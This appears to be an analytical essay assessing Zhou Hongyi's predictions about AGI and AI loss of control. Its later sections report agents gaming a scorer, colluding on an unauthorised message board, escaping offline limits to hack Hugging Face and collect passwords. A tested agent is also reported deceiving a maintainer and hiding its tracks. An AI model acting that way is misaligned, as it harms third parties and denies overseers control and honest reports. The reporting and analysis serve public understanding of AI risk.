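Since the deadline passed, AI has far surpassed the ordinary person in some fields. Epoch AI launched the fourth and hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent of that tier. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem in it that no AI had solved.

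The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved two months later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

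This makes Zhou's October complaint look dated within weeks. He had contrasted beating an ordinary person with being as good as Einstein, and AI had now helped settle a mathematical question that the best mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 150 years.

But Einstein was also good at choosing which questions to work on, and models are still weak at this. Baig, Joren and Benton tested something similar in *TASTE* (August 2026) by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of the two was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Humans were estimated to agree 77 percent of the time, so people find this difficult too. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two of them scored near chance and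 one below it.

A likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof immediately, so a model can try many times and learn from what works. A research proposal may take years to test, and the result also depends on who carries it out. If this explanation is right, AI will keep improving fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which leaves out a lot of ordinary work.

Whether AGI has arrived is still partly a matter of definition, but the case that it has is much stronger than it was in February. An AI that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis is clearly better than most people at mathematics, but that doesn't mean it matches them on most mental tasks. Zhang's second and third stages are even further away.

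### What became of Sora

OpenAI released a second version of Sora in September 2025. The announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), described the first Sora as "the GPT‑1 moment for video". GPT-1 came out in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and few people outside the field noticed it. If the comparison is right, Zhou mistook an early experiment for a nearly finished technology.

OpenAI decided in March 2026 to shut down Sora, then in its second version, because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). The product has been unavailable since 26 April. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reported that the company moved the resources to AI for businesses and to coding tools, and dropped a planned partnership with Disney worth about $1 billion.

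This was a business decision, so it is weak evidence about whether video can teach a machine how the world works. Google and xAI carried on with video, as The Information reported in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, and robots may yet need something like it. But the largest gains after Zhou's post came from models that reason at length in text and write code, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, rather than from video generators. Zhou himself had identified that direction by January 2025, eleven months after he pointed to video.

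In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora research. The founders want to turn Sora into a tool for film-makers.

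## Loss of control, with and without consciousness

In February 2023 Zhou warned that a self-aware ChatGPT might threaten humanity, but he still opposed slowing AI down. Five weeks later Elon Musk and a group of AI experts and executives published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4. Zhou rejected it the next day. Liu reported that he said it was too early to worry about the risks and that failing to develop such models would be the biggest risk to security.

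He may have held both positions because he saw falling behind as the nearer danger. He told Global Times that GPT would matter more than the invention of the internet and would make countries more competitive, so China had to catch up. But this is a poor reason to oppose the pause. By his own estimate, Chinese companies were about two years away from GPT-4, and the letter concerned only stronger models, so a six-month pause would have held back OpenAI but not 360.

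Zhou may have thought that any pause would fail, since he also said that the evolution of AI no longer depended on any individual's will. If its rivals continue, a country that stops alone gives up the benefits and still faces the danger. Every country can reason this way, even if they would all be safer stopping together. Zhou did not state this argument, but it would reconcile his opposition to the pause with his warning.

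His remark that it was too early to worry is harder to defend. He had warned that a threat to humanity might arrive as early as February 2025, and American models could pose that threat no matter how far behind Chinese models were.

His remarks about risk soon became more practical. In August 2023 he told a security conference that AI was causing more problems, and more complex ones, than expected, 环球时报 reported. Users had found ways to talk ChatGPT out of its refusals. ChatGPT also invented answers, which did no harm in a novel but could be disastrous in a medical diagnosis. He proposed using small AI models to screen a large model's inputs and outputs. A filter like this needs little ability and no knowledge of how to commit crimes.

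In March 2024, as a member of China's political advisory body, Zhou proposed that the country regulate AI security, with security standards for large models and evaluations to prevent misuse. His examples of misuse in China Daily were fraud with faked video or audio and sabotage of a country's political and security systems. People commit both, so neither requires a self-aware machine. Unlike a pause, standards are compatible with rapid development, and they would probably create work for security companies.

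### The October 2026 interview

In the October interview with 钛媒体, Zhou called loss of control certain and unavoidable. He pointed to four developments:

1. **Agents can act.** A language model by itself can at worst say something false. An agent can press buttons and run a production line, and companies, factories and cities are connecting agents to their systems.
2. **AI can find software flaws automatically.** Zhou's example was Anthropic's Mythos, which he said found flaws that people could not, and cheaply. He compared a flaw to a back door that someone forgot to lock, which an intruder has to find before doing anything else.
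3. **Hacking skill can be copied.** A human hacker who scores 100 points is rare, he said, but someone with an AI hacker that scores 80 can make a thousand copies, and they don't sleep.
4. **AI may improve itself.** Zhou expected this to outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

He said these developments gave AI great destructive power, which does not mean it was already doing harm. They mainly affect how much damage an uncontrolled AI could do. He described three routes to explain why people would lose control of it.

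Bad people can misuse AI, which Zhou did not consider the AI's own fault. A model can also make random errors because it works with probabilities. Zhou still called AI a "species" because it works this way.

Zhou worried most about losing control of an AI that pursues its goal by any means. He argued that an agent is useless without a goal, but that when the goal is strong enough, the agent's moral training stops working. He compared this to disaster films in which well-dressed people loot supermarkets within a week of the power going off. He said the belief that machines without consciousness won't harm people had been proved wrong.

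He also retold a science-fiction story in which an AI has to make ballpoint pens, runs out of resources and decides to eliminate humans because they compete with it for those resources. The story is very similar to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips. Zhou imagined a country asking an AI to solve global warming, and the AI concluding that humanity was one of the variables.

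His evidence from 360 was less dramatic. In the company's internal safety tests, an agent that found the answers in another folder on the disk always went for them first. He also said that OpenClaw, an agent system 360 had decided not to build on, tested the firewall and tried to manipulate databases when people let it into a company's network. It may have done so only as a means to some other end. Zhou gave no figures for either case, and 360 sells an alternative to OpenClaw.

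### How rewards can teach an agent to cheat

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the program checks only the final answer, an agent that copies the answer scores as well as one that works it out.

Suppose that honest work succeeds 20 percent of the time and looking up the answer succeeds 95 percent of the time. At first the agent looks it up in only 1 percent of its attempts. If each round of training makes the agent use each method in proportion to its share of the previous round's successes, the odds of cheating rise by a factor of 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20) each time. Cheating goes from 1 percent of attempts to about 5, then 19, then 52. Real training is slower and messier, but it also favors cheating, and the process does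 not depend on whether the agent experiences anything.

AI researchers call this reward hacking and knew about it long before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. It kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

Zhou went further and said that every large model trained today tends to stop at nothing. Reward hacking alone doesn't establish this, because an agent that takes a shortcut by copying an answer from an unlocked folder may still refuse to break into another company's computers to get it. In July 2026, however, some agents did break into another company's computers to get an answer.

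### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were involved. OpenAI had been testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could attack software, and had meant to keep the agents offline. The agents got around the restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were also breaking into OpenAI's own research computers until 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

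METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. People had previously thought that only one or two agents took part, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

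The agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI found that most already had the correct answers through cheating but expected the scorer to reject them. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

This strongly supports Zhou's view that a goal can override restrictions. One agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced the behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test.

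Zhou had given much the same explanation within days of OpenAI's announcement, before most of these details were public. In TechWeb's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI模型自主攻击Hugging Face事件真正可怕的地方* (2026), he says people used to worry that AI would be disobedient, but the greater danger now may be that it is too obedient. According to 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026), he also rejected the view that the incident was an AI awakening, calling it a goal-driven loss of control without self-awareness or malice.

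"Too obedient" is only half right, though, because the agents broke OpenAI's rules in pursuit of a high score. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. OpenAI says one cause of the incident was that agents adopted goals from one another. Zhou's account covers only goals that a human gives an agent. If agents can also pick up goals from other agents, checking what people asked them to do won't be enough.

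Opinions differed on how alarming the incident was. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told 中国新闻周刊 in July that people were overestimating the risk of losing control and that AI was still essentially a tool. He spoke a month before the investigators revealed how many agents had taken part.

Those findings changed the mind of Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. In a September column excerpted by 凤凰网, he recalls that he first considered the incident bad but probably not catastrophic, since nobody had died and no critical infrastructure had suffered irreparable damage. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, who felt that the world was now more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though this was an impression rather than a measurement. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated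 to deceive people.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different kind of misconduct in the same month. It had given agents internet access and a cybersecurity challenge, with the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

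In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

Some runs had a faulty setup that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended limits. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI was unsure how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

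When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This fits Zhou's description of an agent that does whatever its goal seems to require. Whether the goal overrode a restriction is less clear, because AISI had not specifically told the agent to avoid manipulating people.

But the test doesn't support his claim about all models. Five of the seven took no unauthorised action, and even Mythos 5 behaved as intended in most of its runs. AISI also cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not yet say how likely such behaviour was outside testing.

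### Harm without consciousness

People had argued that AI could be dangerous without being conscious well before Zhou adopted the view. In the 2023 Scientific American article *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, the consciousness researcher Tamlyn Hunt pointed out that a nuclear bomb can kill millions without being conscious. He thought the language models of the time were probably not conscious, and that the question had little bearing on AI safety. Hunt had signed the open letter that Zhou rejected, and Zhou now agrees with him about the danger but still not about what to do.

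The bomb is an imperfect comparison because a person decides where to drop it. The agents in the July incidents chose targets that nobody had given them, so those incidents are better evidence that a machine can cause harm on its own initiative.

Training, a difficult task and weak safeguards can explain the agents' behaviour in these incidents without any assumption about whether the agents have experiences. That explanation is enough for someone trying to prevent another break-in. The incidents don't prove that AI can cause harm without consciousness, because there is no accepted test that could establish that the agents were not conscious.

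### How certain "certain" is

Zhou told his interviewer that he meant something slightly different by loss of control than the American companies did. He compared AI to a pet that he considered certain to escape, though he left open how much harm it would do. If a mouse gets out, the owner loses a mouse, but an escaped tiger is dangerous.

In this broad sense he is probably right, because people run agents so often. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100,000 runs goes wrong is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or more than 99.99 percent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

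In a stronger sense, loss of control means the people in charge can't reliably stop or correct the system. The Hugging Face break-in came close to this for a while. OpenAI cleared the message board in early July without understanding its significance, but the agents rebuilt it within days and kept going until a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it. Both organisations regained control, so neither case shows that people are bound to lose it permanently.

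Several of the causes also look like human mistakes that people can fix. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Giving agents an acceptable way to give up might therefore have prevented much of the trouble. At AISI, nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, evaluators told Claude that it had no internet access when a configuration error had connected it.

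Zhou would presumably reply that fixing one cause leaves others. He said an agent may need to do ten things to reach its goal, and one of them may conflict with human interests. That is a good reason to expect more incidents but a weaker reason to expect disasters. Zhou said loss of control would probably not have such serious consequences today, but he was more worried about the next two or three years if AI becomes good at improving itself.

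### Who benefits from the alarm

Zhou suspects that American companies exaggerate their incidents. He joked that a company would now be embarrassed to claim AGI without a story about its model escaping or hacking someone. He said the companies were speeding up AI development while calling for it to slow down. In his view, they want strict regulation that newcomers can't meet, much as countries with nuclear weapons want to stop others from getting them. He thinks they also want Washington to tighten sanctions on China and slow the spread of free, open Chinese models.

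The last charge has some basis. According to 钛媒体, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that the industry had long hidden the technology's risks from the public. His company meanwhile kept building stronger models. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" for the world and added that other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. A company that wanted to restrict open models could use that argument.

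But the Hugging Face incident was not a publicity stunt. The victim disclosed it before OpenAI did, and METR and Redwood took no payment for their investigation, though OpenAI limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour in one week of July, so they did not assess the company's safeguards. The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own work, because the company quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. AISI does not sell models, so it has no sales to gain from publicity.

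Zhou didn't dismiss the incidents either. He thought the danger was real, though many of the details were overblown. He said some people in China believe American warnings are a trick to make the country slow down, and he rejected that view.

The same suspicion applies to Zhou. In June 2026, according to 钛媒体, he said that the makers of large models would wipe out traditional security companies. 360 therefore badly needs a new business. His answer to uncontrolled AI is to use AI guards that watch a company's agents and can shut them down. 新浪网 followed his comments on Hugging Face with praise for 360's products.

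A commercial motive doesn't make him wrong, and independent investigators support much of his explanation. But his remedy is hard to reconcile with his argument. If every trained model tends to pursue its goal by any means, the guards will too, and AI systems meant to work separately can end up cooperating, as the agents at OpenAI did. The other measures he recommended in July include giving agents as little access as possible, isolating their networks and requiring confirmation of critical actions. These avoid the problem better because they work even if the guard can't be trusted, although isolation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI.
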